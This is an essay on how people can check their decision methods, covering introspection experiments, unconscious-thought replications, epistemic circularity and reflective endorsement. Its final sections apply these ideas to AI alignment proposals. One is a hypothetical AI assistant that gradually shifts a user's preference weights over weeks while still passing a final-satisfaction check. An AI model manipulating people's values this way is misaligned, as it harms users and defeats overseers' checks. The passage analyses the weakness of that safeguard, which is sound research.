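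People might also prefer overall ratings because the list omits something that should count, a problem Fischer raised in discussing missing attributes. Ana can fairly count her memories of a happier house in favour of flat B, since she will live there. The interviewer is choosing for an employer and has less right to add private considerations. Preferring whole judgment could therefore be a reasonable response to an incomplete list for Ana, but a way around the rules for the interviewer.

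In the experiment with college applicants, people also tended to trust a weighting method less the more difficult they found it. A method may be difficult because it requires trade-offs people would rather avoid or because its questions are confusing, and only confusing questions would be a good reason to distrust it.

Arkes and colleagues' participants preferred overall ratings, although their separate ratings better predicted which of the 10 colleges they would choose. People can therefore approve of a procedure that predicts their choices less well than another. The preference for overall ratings doesn't contradict De Neys and Raoelison's finding that people think more highly of those who deliberate, because someone can spend an hour thinking about a college and still give it a single overall rating.

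## Experiments in which giving reasons changes preferences

Filling in a table might change what Ana wants, in which case her verdict afterwards would be a poor check on the table. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) looked for such changes in two experiments with college students, and concluded that analysing reasons can also make choices worse. Comparing groups was enough to show that preferences had changed, but showing that they had changed for the worse required a standard, for which Wilson and Schooler used expert opinion.

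### Strawberry jam

Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* describes Study 1, in which 49 students tasted five strawberry jams. One group was told to analyse why they felt as they did about each jam. After tasting, they listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one, supposedly to organize their thoughts. Their sheets were then thrown away, so they had no need to defend their ratings to anyone. The control group wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at college. A second experimenter, who didn't know which questionnaire each student had filled in, then asked everyone to rate the jams from 1 to 9.

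The magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, based on ratings by seven trained tasters. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the tasters' was 0.55 in the control group. Among students who had listed reasons, it was 0.11, which was not reliably different from zero.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people often don't know why they like something. When they have to give reasons, they think of features that are easy to name and sound plausible but may have had little to do with their first reaction. A student might enjoy a jam, find that she can describe only its lumpy texture, and decide that she doesn't like it much after all.

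### Nine psychology courses

In Study 2, 243 students read detailed information about nine psychology courses. The control group only read it. Another group wrote down why they might or might not want to take each course, and a third rated whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to enrol. The experts this time were students who had already taken the courses.

Both kinds of introspection, giving reasons and rating everything, led students to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's did. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Thinking Too Much*, the effect was stronger in the group that rated everything. Students who gave reasons did not differ significantly from the control group in the courses they said they preferred. But both introspecting groups were less likely than the control group to register for the highly rated courses.

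Wilson and Schooler think that rating everything does harm in a different way from listing reasons, by moderating people's judgments so that they see less difference between the options. This could happen if people who consider every item start to give them all similar weight. In Ana's original table, flat A wins narrowly with the commute-first weights, but B would win by about 6.3 to 6.0 if commute, light and rent each had a third of the weight.

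Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, modified the course experiment to study how the effect arises. Students who reflected on their decision processes generally distinguished less between important and unimportant information than the control group did. They also indicated that they had not weighted the information as they should have. The standard in the second result is the students' own view of what mattered, though they might have formed that view only after the researchers asked about it.

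The group that rated everything came close to using a table like Ana's, but no stated rule combined their ratings of the parts into a verdict. Each student still had to form an overall impression with all those ratings in mind. These experiments therefore test overall judgment after some analysis. They don't show how well the students would have done if someone had asked them for weights and added up the weighted scores.

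### Why a student should agree with the experts

The control group's ratings of the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' ranking, which the students had not seen. This suggests that students and trained tasters respond to some of the same qualities. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guess at what a typical student enjoys, which supports using it as the standard. But this argument assumes that the control group's ratings show what students enjoy, and those ratings were overall judgments made without analysis. Someone who doubted that such judgments reveal what people value would have no reason to accept the ranking either.

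Neither group of students influenced the tasters' ranking, but it may measure the quality of the jam rather than what a student values. Even if the tasters know which jam is better, a student who likes very sweet jam isn't mistaken about her own tastes when a trained taster marks it down for sweetness.

The correlation might also have fallen because listing reasons helped each student discover her own peculiar tastes. That would reduce agreement with any shared ranking, just as being misled by the reasons would. But if the students had discovered their real tastes, their new preferences should last. Wilson's other research counts against this explanation, since the attitudes people express after analysing their reasons have tended to predict their later behaviour poorly.

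The experts had also analyzed the jams, each rating every jam on 16 sensory characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma. Students who reacted to a jam as a whole came closer to the experts' ratings than students who tried to analyze it. The problem may therefore be analyzing a jam without the vocabulary or practice to do it well.

The course evaluations are a better standard because the people who gave them had attended the lectures, so they knew something that a student choosing from a description doesn't. Still, a student who wants to become a therapist may have good reason to take a badly rated course on clinical methods.

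Even if expert opinion isn't the standard, the experiments show that asking people for reasons can change the preference those reasons are supposed to explain. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats Ana's written reasons as a record of what she valued at the door, but it doesn't show that her new preference is worse than her old one.

### A poster to take home

Wilson and his colleagues accepted that their standard was "open to question", since it is hard to criticize choices that people are happy with. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues instead asked people how happy they were with their choices.

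Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". As in the jam study, some of the women first wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of the women then rated the posters.

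The experimenter announced that the session was over and offered each woman a poster as a thank-you present. The experimenter left the room while the woman chose, and couldn't tell afterward which poster was gone because they were all rolled up with only the blank side showing. In the control group, 20 of 21 women took a painting. Among the women who had given reasons, 14 of 22 took a painting and eight took a humorous poster.

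An average of 25 days later, another experimenter phoned and asked whether the women still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it over the summer. The experimenter also asked how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. The first eight participants waited about six months for this call, but leaving them out made almost no difference to the results. The researchers reached 40 of the women and put their answers on a common scale with an average of about zero. The control group scored 0.26 and the group that had given reasons scored −0.26, a statistically significant difference.

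Just before choosing, the women who gave reasons rated the poster they were about to pick slightly higher than the control group rated theirs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that giving reasons temporarily changed the women's attitudes. On average, these women listed 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, even though women in the control group didn't much care for those posters. Their ratings then correlated strongly with their reasons (0.93 on average). Once the poster was on the wall, they presumably stopped analysing it and went back to seeing it as they normally would.

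The women who gave reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than the women in the control group who took one, by nearly 0.4 on the same scale after adjusting for how much they had liked it beforehand. This fits less well with the explanation that regret came from picking the wrong kind of poster, since both groups picked the same kind. The women's own choices determined which group they fell into, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that giving reasons might reduce enjoyment even when it doesn't change the choice.

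Giving reasons may also have less effect on people who know more about the subject. Among women who had taken few art courses, satisfaction scores were 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 in the group that gave reasons. Among those who had taken more, the scores were 0.14 and −0.02. The difference between these two effects was not significant by itself, but a test of the specific pattern the researchers predicted was significant.

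### What later satisfaction can show

Later satisfaction has clear advantages over expert opinion because it is the person's own judgment, made after living with the choice. If Ana took flat A because of her table and spent her first month there missing the kitchen in flat B, she would have some evidence that she had given light too little weight in the table.

She would not find out whether she would have been happier in B, where the lorries might have bothered her all month. The poster study partly avoids this problem by randomly assigning women to give reasons or not. It can show that giving reasons lowered satisfaction on average, but not which woman would have been happier with which poster.

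Research on cognitive dissonance has also found that people tend to grow fonder of whatever they have chosen, so a satisfied owner may have adapted to a poor choice. Wilson and colleagues reasonably point out that this makes their result more striking, because the women who gave reasons ended up less satisfied despite this tendency. But if two groups end up equally satisfied, adaptation could be hiding a real difference in the quality of their choices.

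More basically, judging the choices by what the women said on the phone may favour the control group. If Wilson and colleagues are right about what happened, the women on the phone were judging their posters in their usual, unanalysed way, as the control group had when choosing. If the caller had asked everyone to write down reasons again before answering, the women who chose a humorous poster for its cheerful message might have been delighted with it.

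The tilt seems defensible for a poster, since people hang one up mainly to enjoy looking at it and rarely analyse it while they do. It would be harder to defend for choices that mainly affect someone else. Wilson and colleagues themselves say that analysing one's reasons could help change racial prejudice. If a landlord reasoned his way out of a prejudice, let a flat to a family he would once have turned away, and felt uneasy about it three weeks later, his unease would not show that his reasoning had gone wrong.

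Ana's choice falls between these cases. How much she enjoys the kitchen matters a great deal, but so does whether she can afford the rent, and she could feel content for a month before she had trouble paying her bills.

### How far the finding extends

Wilson and colleagues say they are not criticizing introspection in general. In other studies, people who concentrated on their feelings without explaining them did not show the same disruption. Reasons are also less likely to mislead when there are only a few plausible ones. For example, people who like a can opener can probably say why, because they are more likely to like it for opening cans than for some quality they can't describe.

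The students in these experiments had only a few minutes to think. Benjamin Franklin spent three or four days on his lists of pros and cons, writing down motives as they occurred to him (his advice to the scientist Joseph Priestley appears in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*). More time might bring back considerations that were hard to put into words at first. But Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

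Other kinds of reflection can help by other standards. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that people who had a chance to think about themselves were particularly likely to rate themselves as their friends did. Friends have watched how a person behaves, though they could share her illusions about herself.

### Deliberation without attention

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and three colleagues went further and argued in *Science* that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after the same period of conscious thought. The theory behind this claim is that unconscious thought can handle much more information than conscious thought and continues while a person does something else.

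In the standard experiment, participants read 12 facts about each of four cars, one fact at a time. Some then think carefully about the cars for a few minutes, while others do an unrelated task, such as a word puzzle. Everyone then picks a car. The best car is by definition the one with the largest number of desirable properties. In a later replication, the best option had nine desirable properties out of 12, two others had six and the worst had three.

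This standard gives every property equal weight. Suppose three of the 12 properties matter five times as much to Ana as each of the other nine. An option with all nine minor properties and none of the major ones scores 9 by her weights. An option with all three major properties and three minor ones scores 18. By the experiment's standard, the first is the right answer, because it has nine good properties rather than six. If conscious thought helped people apply their own priorities, it could therefore lower their scores in the experiment. The claim about unanalysed judgment rested on agreement with a formula that adds up separate properties and ignores how much each one matters to the person choosing.

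### The attempt to replicate it

Many researchers tried to reproduce the effect, with mixed results. Acker's *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* reported a test of 98 Australian students and a meta-analysis of 17 experiments, and found little evidence for the effect. Only five of the 17 experiments had found a significant advantage for distraction, and these had the largest effects but the smallest samples. Supporters of the theory replied in 2011 with their own meta-analysis, which found a small overall benefit and listed conditions that seemed to make it larger.

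*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment designed to meet all of those conditions. In it, 399 students in Amsterdam each chose one of four cars and one of four apartments. Before one choice they did a word puzzle for three minutes, and before the other they deliberated, either for three minutes or for as long as they liked. They chose the option with the most good properties 61.9% of the time after the puzzle and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.2% and 55.6%.

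Six earlier experiments by supporters had found a much larger gap, in which 62% of distracted participants chose the best option compared with 31% of those who deliberated. Nieuwenstein and colleagues used these experiments to work out what a supporter should have predicted. Their own results were about 7.8 times more likely if there was no effect than if that prediction was right.

They also combined 61 published comparisons, including their own. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. The average benefit of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations. But the significant benefits came from the less precise studies, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that the results of equally precise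 studies scatter evenly around the true effect, which may not hold exactly. The large experiment's result doesn't depend on that assumption.

These results don't support the opposite claim that deliberation leads to better choices. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and Nieuwenstein and colleagues think that most participants in such experiments make up their minds while reading. The students who deliberated also had to work from memory, with only the names and pictures of the options on the screen. Ana has her table in front of her, which could help her a great deal with 48 separate facts.

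The failure to replicate also concerns only one kind of standard. Nieuwenstein and colleagues excluded eight comparisons that used later satisfaction, because they wanted studies that measured the same thing. In medicine, where whether a diagnosis is right doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no significant contribution of unconscious thought to accuracy. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis used consistency as the standard in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, and argued that too much thinking makes preferences less consistent. This is compatible with Ravinder's finding in favour of decomposed judgments, because a person can deliberate at length without scoring anything.

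### Newell and Shanks's criticism

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks criticize the wider literature that credits people with a clever unconscious. They argue that researchers have often measured awareness badly, overlooked simpler explanations of famous results, and accepted conclusions too readily because they were appealing. A commentary on their review, *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?* (2014), adds that there is no convincing evidence that these supposedly unconscious processes are superior.

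They also suggest that, in experiments like the jam study, asking for reasons may lead people to take new considerations into account. A student could have known why she liked a jam at first, then changed her mind because the questionnaire made her think about its texture. The change in her ratings would not show that her original preference had hidden causes. This weakens Wilson and Schooler's account of why preferences change, but people's preferences still changed, which is what matters for anyone who wants to use Ana's considered judgment to check her table.

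Newell and Shanks returned to the subject in their 2023 book *Open Minded*. According to Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, they argue in part that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on judgment fails to replicate. That is clearly true of deliberation without attention, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the jam study or the poster study on giving reasons. Those studies had only 49 and 43 participants, so chance could explain much of their results. The course study was larger and found a weaker effect of giving reasons than of rating everything.

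| Study | Manipulation | Standard | Result | Replication status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Schooler, jams | Listing reasons | Trained tasters' ratings | Correlation of 0.11 with reasons, 0.55 without | No direct replication found |
| Wilson and Schooler, courses | Listing reasons, or rating every piece of information | Opinions of former students | Both groups' choices matched the standard less well, especially after rating everything | No direct replication found; Tordesillas and Chaiken used a modified version and found that introspection blurred the difference between important and unimportant information |
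| Wilson and colleagues, posters | Listing reasons | The chooser's own satisfaction, usually about 25 days later | Lower satisfaction after giving reasons | No direct replication found |
| Dijksterhuis and colleagues, complex choices | Distraction instead of deliberation | The option with the most desirable properties | Better choices after distraction | Not reproduced by Nieuwenstein and colleagues with 399 people; average effect near zero after correction for unpublished studies |

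## When a method is judged by standards it produces

If Ana's evening with her table changed what she wants, she is not a good judge of whether the evening helped. She would face a different problem if she used the table to check its own results. Both problems are forms of circularity, but fixing one may not fix the other.

### A circular check and a changed judge

Suppose Ana wants to know whether her table picks the flats that match her values. She reviews 20 pairs of flats and counts the table's winner in each pair as the flat she values more, so the table scores 20 out of 20 by definition. This is epistemic circularity, which means using beliefs obtained by a method to support that method's reliability. Ana's tastes haven't changed, and the only problem is that her evidence comes from the table she is testing.

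Now suppose Ana spends six months on a course that teaches people to plan their lives around measurable goals. She arrives loving sunny kitchens and leaves caring mostly about her commute. When her sister asks whether the course was worth it, Ana says it cured her of being sentimental. This is self-ratification, in which a process changes someone and the changed person approves of it. Ana may have formed this opinion by consulting her feelings rather than by using the course's methods, but the course had changed those feelings.

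A second source of evidence would help Ana check the table, but it would help less with her verdict on the course, because the course has also shaped how she would weigh that evidence. The two problems can occur together, for example if the course taught Ana to use tables and she then made one to evaluate the course.

People who distrust tables can fall into the same circle. Suppose a friend says Ana should trust her gut because its verdicts are obviously right. If he counts flat B as right because it felt right, her gut also scores 20 out of 20. He might say instead that first impressions clearly go deeper than reasons, but if this only seems clear to him, he is relying on another intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was like asking a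 man whether he is honest, since a liar would also say yes.

### Alston on what the circle rules out

The philosopher William Alston, who first used "epistemic circularity" in this sense, thought it was a less serious problem than people suppose. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a track record. One person believes there is a goldfinch outside the window, another looks, and they repeat this with many beliefs until they find that, say, 97% were true. But the second person was also using sense perception. A camera wouldn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph. Successful predictions wouldn't help either, because someone has to observe whether they came true.

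The track-record argument is not logically circular. Its premises are about goldfinches and trees, and the reliability of perception is not one of them, though people who use the argument assume it in practice. Alston thinks the argument can still work. Suppose people are justified in believing that there is a tree in front of them if it looks that way and they have no reason to doubt it. They can then be justified in believing the premises without first having a justified belief that perception is reliable, and the premises can support that conclusion. If people did need that further belief, it would be arbitrary not to require another belief to support it, and so on without end.

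The circle still limits what the argument can do. It can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person would reject its premises. It also can't provide what Alston calls "full reflective assurance", which requires justifying every premise and principle used. Anyone who tries will eventually need the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular. On this view, people can be justified in trusting their eyes even if they can't justify every premise and principle behind that trust.

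Alston's defence is little help in choosing between methods. He later pointed out, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, a gazer could also use its track record to show that it was. Ana's table and her gut each score 20 out of 20 by their own records, yet they disagree about some of the flats. At least one of the records must be wrong, and she can't work out which from the records alone.

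### Roxanne's petrol gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel argued that theories like Alston's make knowledge too easy. In his example, Roxanne believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked whether it is. When it reads "full", she believes that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, so she concludes that it was right this time. After many days of this, she has a perfect record for the gauge and infers that it is reliable.

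Vogel calls this bootstrapping and uses it to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her reasoning from many cases are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that she has learned something about the gauge. But she has never compared the gauge with anything else, so Vogel concludes that reliabilism is wrong.

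Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, explains more precisely what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure. He starts from an old idea that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined that conclusion. Before she begins, Roxanne has no justification for thinking that the gauge is reliable. She can foresee that she will find no evidence against its reliability, since she will count every reading as correct. If her procedure could still justify trusting the gauge, it would be what Titelbaum calls a "no-lose investigation".

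He compares Ana to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear much the same stories either way, so even true stories give him no reason to believe that the jester is a ladies' man. Ana's 20 out of 20 is uninformative for the same reason.

Ruling out bootstrapping altogether is difficult. If people had to know that a source was reliable before learning anything from it, they would need other knowledge to establish its reliability, and that knowledge would have to come from a source too. This is the ancient problem of the criterion, and it could leave people knowing nothing. Ana probably has to start by trusting some of her own judgments, but that doesn't mean she should trust a method more because its own results support it.

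### Rules that support themselves

An argument can also be circular because it relies on the rule of inference it is meant to support. Paul Boghossian discusses such "rule-circular" arguments in *Knowledge of Logic* (2000). For example, modus ponens is the rule that lets someone infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. Suppose a logician argues, "If modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood, then it is valid. It never does. Therefore, it is valid." The logician has used modus ponens to draw that conclusion.

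Boghossian thinks some arguments of this kind can justify their conclusions. Certain rules help give words their meaning. For example, someone who was never willing to use modus ponens would arguably not understand "if". People are therefore entitled to use the rule before defending it.

Boghossian needs a restriction like this because terrible rules can also be used to justify themselves. In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules. One may infer "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q". Together, the rules let anyone infer any statement from any other, including the statement that the rules for "tonk" are valid. Boghossian excludes them because they don't give "tonk" a genuine meaning.

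Neither of Ana's methods seems to qualify for this defence. Someone can refuse to multiply scores by weights, or ignore first impressions, and still understand the word "prefer". A better candidate is the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Many philosophers think this is part of what "better" means, although some deny it. But the rule wouldn't favour the table, because Ana could also rank flats consistently by feel.

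### Goodman's virtuous circle and Cummins's telescope

Nelson Goodman defended a different circle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), in which rules of inference and the particular inferences people accept justify each other through mutual adjustment. He called this circle virtuous. Rawls later extended the method to ethics as reflective equilibrium.

Ana's method is certainly better than Roxanne's, because it can lead her to reject a rule. She tried the principle that one should always save as many lives as possible, but gave it up because it required framing an innocent person. If a principle survives many such conflicts, she has learned that it fits her other beliefs.

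But a rule and the judgments it fits can be wrong together. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised this objection in 1980, using the gambler's fallacy. A gambler who sees five reds in a row at roulette may feel that black is due and also accept the general rule that luck soon evens out. Because his feeling and his rule agree, he has no reason to revise either, and Goodman's account seems to count his inference as justified. He could check a record of past spins and find that black is no more likely after five reds. Ana has no similar record to check for a mistake shared by her principles and her moral verdicts.

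Robert Cummins makes this point in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998). Before scientists rely on an instrument, they calibrate it against something they can check in another way. For example, they can point a telescope at a distant building and then walk over to look at it. Cummins argues that philosophers have not calibrated their intuitions and face a dilemma if they try. To calibrate their intuitions about fairness, they would need another way to find out what is fair, but if they had one, they wouldn't need the intuitions.

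The first half of the dilemma needs more argument, because people can calibrate a telescope on buildings and then use it on the moon, where they can't check what they see, as long as they have reason to think it works the same way there. The second half may also rule out relying on sense perception. Alston's argument suggests that nobody can calibrate sense perception as a whole, but few people would stop relying on it for that reason.

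Still, Cummins's demand is reasonable when two methods disagree. Ana could spend a night in flat B to test her feeling that the lorries would wake her. If she was right, she would have some reason to trust her forecasts about noise elsewhere. The test would give her much less reason to trust her feeling that a good night's sleep matters more than a sunny kitchen, because that feeling is not a forecast.

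### A faculty that examines itself

Christine Korsgaard's reflective endorsement test, set out in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), applies a faculty, such as the moral sense, to its own workings. If the faculty approves of them, its verdicts pass the test and gain authority from this self-examination.

Korsgaard finds this test in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume explains moral approval through sympathy, which makes people feel pleasure at character traits that are useful or agreeable to others. He adds that when people consider this source of their moral sense, they approve of it too, because they admire sympathy with others. He thinks this approval strengthens morality, even though his explanation reduces it to a feeling.

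The test is not trivial, because Hume thinks reason fails it. Anyone who reaches a conclusion should allow for the chance that they reasoned badly. But their estimate of that chance could also be wrong, so they should make another allowance, and so on. If each allowance reduced their confidence by a tenth, about 12% of it would remain after 20 allowances. The argument is doubtful, since a second look can raise confidence as well as lower it. But if Hume is right, applying the rules of reason consistently undermines reason itself.

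Suppose Ana examines her love of sunlight and traces it to a house where she was happy. She is glad to have kept something from that time, so the liking passes. If she had traced it to years of kitchen advertisements, it might have failed. Passing shows that she can know where the liking came from and still act on it without feeling at odds with herself, but not that flat B would suit her. Her caution about money, which favours flat A, might also pass if she admires the parents who taught it to her. Bad dispositions can pass too, since a snob may be pleased to learn that his snobbery comes from a refined upbringing.

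Korsgaard could accept this, because she does not offer the test as evidence of moral facts independent of what people endorse. She thinks a value gets its authority from reflective endorsement, so asking whether the endorsed value is accurate misses the point. But someone who treats endorsement as evidence of what Ana values needs to know how often mistaken dispositions pass the test.

### Kornblith's doubts and the value of company

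Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) argues that philosophers have greatly overrated reflection. Ambardekar's reply, *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (*Ergo*, 2024), divides the criticism into two arguments.

The first argument is that reflection is reliable only if people can tell why they hold their beliefs, and they often can't. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose the stockings at the right end of a row four times as often as those at the left end. When asked why, they mentioned the knit or the workmanship. The second argument is that reflection rarely changes people's minds for the better. They remember the evidence for what they already believe, look for faults in the rest, and may end up more confident without being more accurate.

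Ambardekar answers the first argument with the example of a detective who believes the butler committed a murder. The detective doesn't know what made him believe this, and would invent reasons if he tried to explain it. But he can go through the evidence again, and when he finds that a businessman planted some of it to frame the butler, he corrects his belief without learning where it came from.

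This works for beliefs about who committed a murder, but it helps Korsgaard's test less when the question is where a liking came from. If Ana is wrong about why she loves sunlight, she may be endorsing a false account of herself.

In reply to the second argument, Ambardekar says that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone. People are better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. In a 2016 study, Trouche and colleagues tried to pass off participants' own arguments as someone else's, and more than half of those who were fooled rejected their own argument. Groups can also do much better than individuals on problems with a right answer. Ambardekar cites a report that 83% of people who take the Cognitive Reflection Test alone get at least one of its three questions wrong, while nobody in groups of three or more does.

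Ambardekar claims only that Kornblith has not shown social reflection to be unreliable. Discussion can entrench people's views on religion, politics or morality, especially when they disagree deeply, although moderate disagreement seems to help. Discussion is also less able to settle questions about someone's values. A person who sees the answer to the bat-and-ball problem can prove it to the others. Ana's sister can point out that the table leaves out the service charge, but she can't prove how much light should matter to Ana. And if everyone in the discussion had taken the same six-month course, their agreement would be little evidence that the course had improved them.

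### How little self-approval shows

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers whether a process of reflection is the right one if the person who went through it would choose it, and concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap." Suppose a process leaves someone caring about Y and implies that they should pursue Y. Because they now care about Y, they have an obvious reason to endorse the process, and this could be true of almost any Y. Someone who brainwashed Ana into wanting as many paperclips as possible could probably also get her to say that the experience had shown her the truth.

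A theory can contain a similar loop even if nobody is brainwashed. Carlsmith considers the theory that something is good if a person would believe it good when fully informed. Suppose Ana becomes fully informed and wonders whether pleasure is good. According to the theory, she should ask whether she would believe it good with full information. But she already has full information and is still trying to decide. She can escape the loop by making up her mind, and whatever she decides will then be right according to the theory.

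Bayes' rule shows how much evidence self-approval provides. Suppose Ana thinks a method is equally likely to be good or bad. Good methods approve of themselves 95% of the time, meaning that they lead their users to approve of them, and bad methods do so 90% of the time. If the method approves of itself, the probability that it is good is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 0.51

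If it rejects itself, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.025 / 0.075 ≈ 0.33

Approval raises Ana's credence by just over one percentage point, and rejection lowers it by nearly 17. Unlike Roxanne's procedure, Ana's test can produce evidence against the method, so it can also produce evidence for it. But Ana should expect approval 92.5% of the time, so she learns little when she gets it.

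The result depends on the difference between the two rates, which are invented here.

| Good methods that approve of themselves | Bad methods that approve of themselves | Credence after approval | Credence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 95% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

In the second row, bad methods usually fail their own test, so passing it is good evidence for the method. In the third row, bad methods always produce approval, as thorough brainwashing might, while good ones occasionally leave people with doubts, so approval is slight evidence against the method.

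Asking Ana again wouldn't help much. If ten approvals were independent, they would raise her credence from 50% to about 63% in the first case. But if the course has made her approve of it, she will probably give the same answer all ten times.

### Every check invites another

Having someone check each step of the process could make approval more demanding, but the check has its own steps, which could also be mistaken. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that ten more copies would endorse each step after thinking about it for another thousand years. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years or another level of checking, since a longer process might always catch a mistake that a shorter one missed.

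Alston's search for full reflective assurance has no satisfactory end either, but he can explain why people may stop. If perception is reliable, their beliefs about trees can be justified even though nobody has checked every assumption behind them. The result of Carlsmith's process, however, is supposed to determine what is valuable for him, so there is no independent fact for it to match. If he stops at ten copies, nothing outside the process makes that the right place to stop.

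The difficulty is therefore greatest for someone who wants a process to define what a person values. If Ana only wants to improve on her first impression, she can stop when another week of thought would probably change little and might mean losing both flats.

One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay recommends small steps, hoping that the person at each step can approve the next. Ana might approve of spending a weekend near flat B and then, knowing more about the street, decide whether to talk to the neighbours. She would judge each step before it could change her, so nobody would have to accept the person she ended up as just because that person was pleased with the result.

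But many small changes can add up to a change she would have refused. Suppose each step moves a hundredth of the total weight in her table from light to the commute, and she thinks each step is too small to matter. If both weights start at 0.4, eight steps lower light to 0.32 and raise the commute to 0.48. Flat B led by 6.6 to 6.0 at the start, but flat A now leads by 6.32 to 6.28.

### Endorsement at the end of an interaction

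*Constructive Alignment* deals with AI systems that could change people in this way. The paper treats a person's preferences as something that evolves during their interaction with a system, and proposes several limits on how the system may influence them. One limit is reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of the interaction, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at its end, time T. The system is acceptable on this count only if

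D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ, judged by their final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. The aim is to exclude systems that give people what they want now and leave them regretting it later. That is a sensible aim, but the system has helped to shape the person who gives the verdict.

Suppose an AI assistant spends eight weeks telling Ana about the benefits of a short commute, her weights shift as in the last example, and she takes flat A. By her final weights, A is the better flat, so if D compares only the flats, her dissatisfaction is zero and the assistant passes. By her original weights, she is 0.6 points worse off than in flat B. A manipulative assistant would also have left her satisfied, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that this one treated her well.

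The proposal partly protects against this because D covers the whole interaction. Ana could be happy with flat A and still object to how the assistant persuaded her, but only if she knew what it had done and it hadn't weakened her dislike of manipulation.

The paper also limits how far a system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. Suppose Ana's weight on light would have stayed at 0.4 under the baseline, and the limit allows that weight alone to differ by up to 0.05. The assistant could lower it only to 0.35. If the weight taken from light went to the commute, flat B would still win by 6.4 to 6.2. A limit of 0.1 would allow everything the assistant did in the example. The paper describes this as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula measures how far Ana is from the baseline at each moment, not how much she has changed since a week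 earlier. The assistant could therefore make the whole permitted shift in one evening, as long as it also stayed within a separate limit on the total over time.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a letting agent who would have praised short commutes just as persuasively, the assistant has not influenced Ana at all by this measure. If the baseline is leaving her alone, a sound argument that changed her mind could exceed the limit. The paper accepts that choosing a baseline involves value judgments, and says that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination.

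Another rule requires that the factual errors behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. This would stop the assistant from misleading Ana about the lorries, but the assistant could still dwell on true facts about commuting and rarely mention the kitchen.

The paper notes that one could require endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. If someone asked Ana every week, her earlier answers would show that she had once clearly preferred B. Whoever asked would still have to decide which answer should count. In the first week, the assistant had not yet influenced Ana, but she had also not yet tried the commute from either flat.

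## Tests that do not assume their own answer

Timing a journey is a fair test of how well Ana's two methods predict how long it will take, but few questions about values have answers that anyone can establish independently of the methods being tested.

### Debate and the known-answer dilemma

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* faces this problem with debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Because the systems learn only to win, the scheme relies on the hypothesis that the most convincing argument leads to a true answer when both sides argue as well as possible.

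In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no better objection, Bali wins. The judge only has to follow the argument and check a fact, and doesn't need to have thought of the passport.

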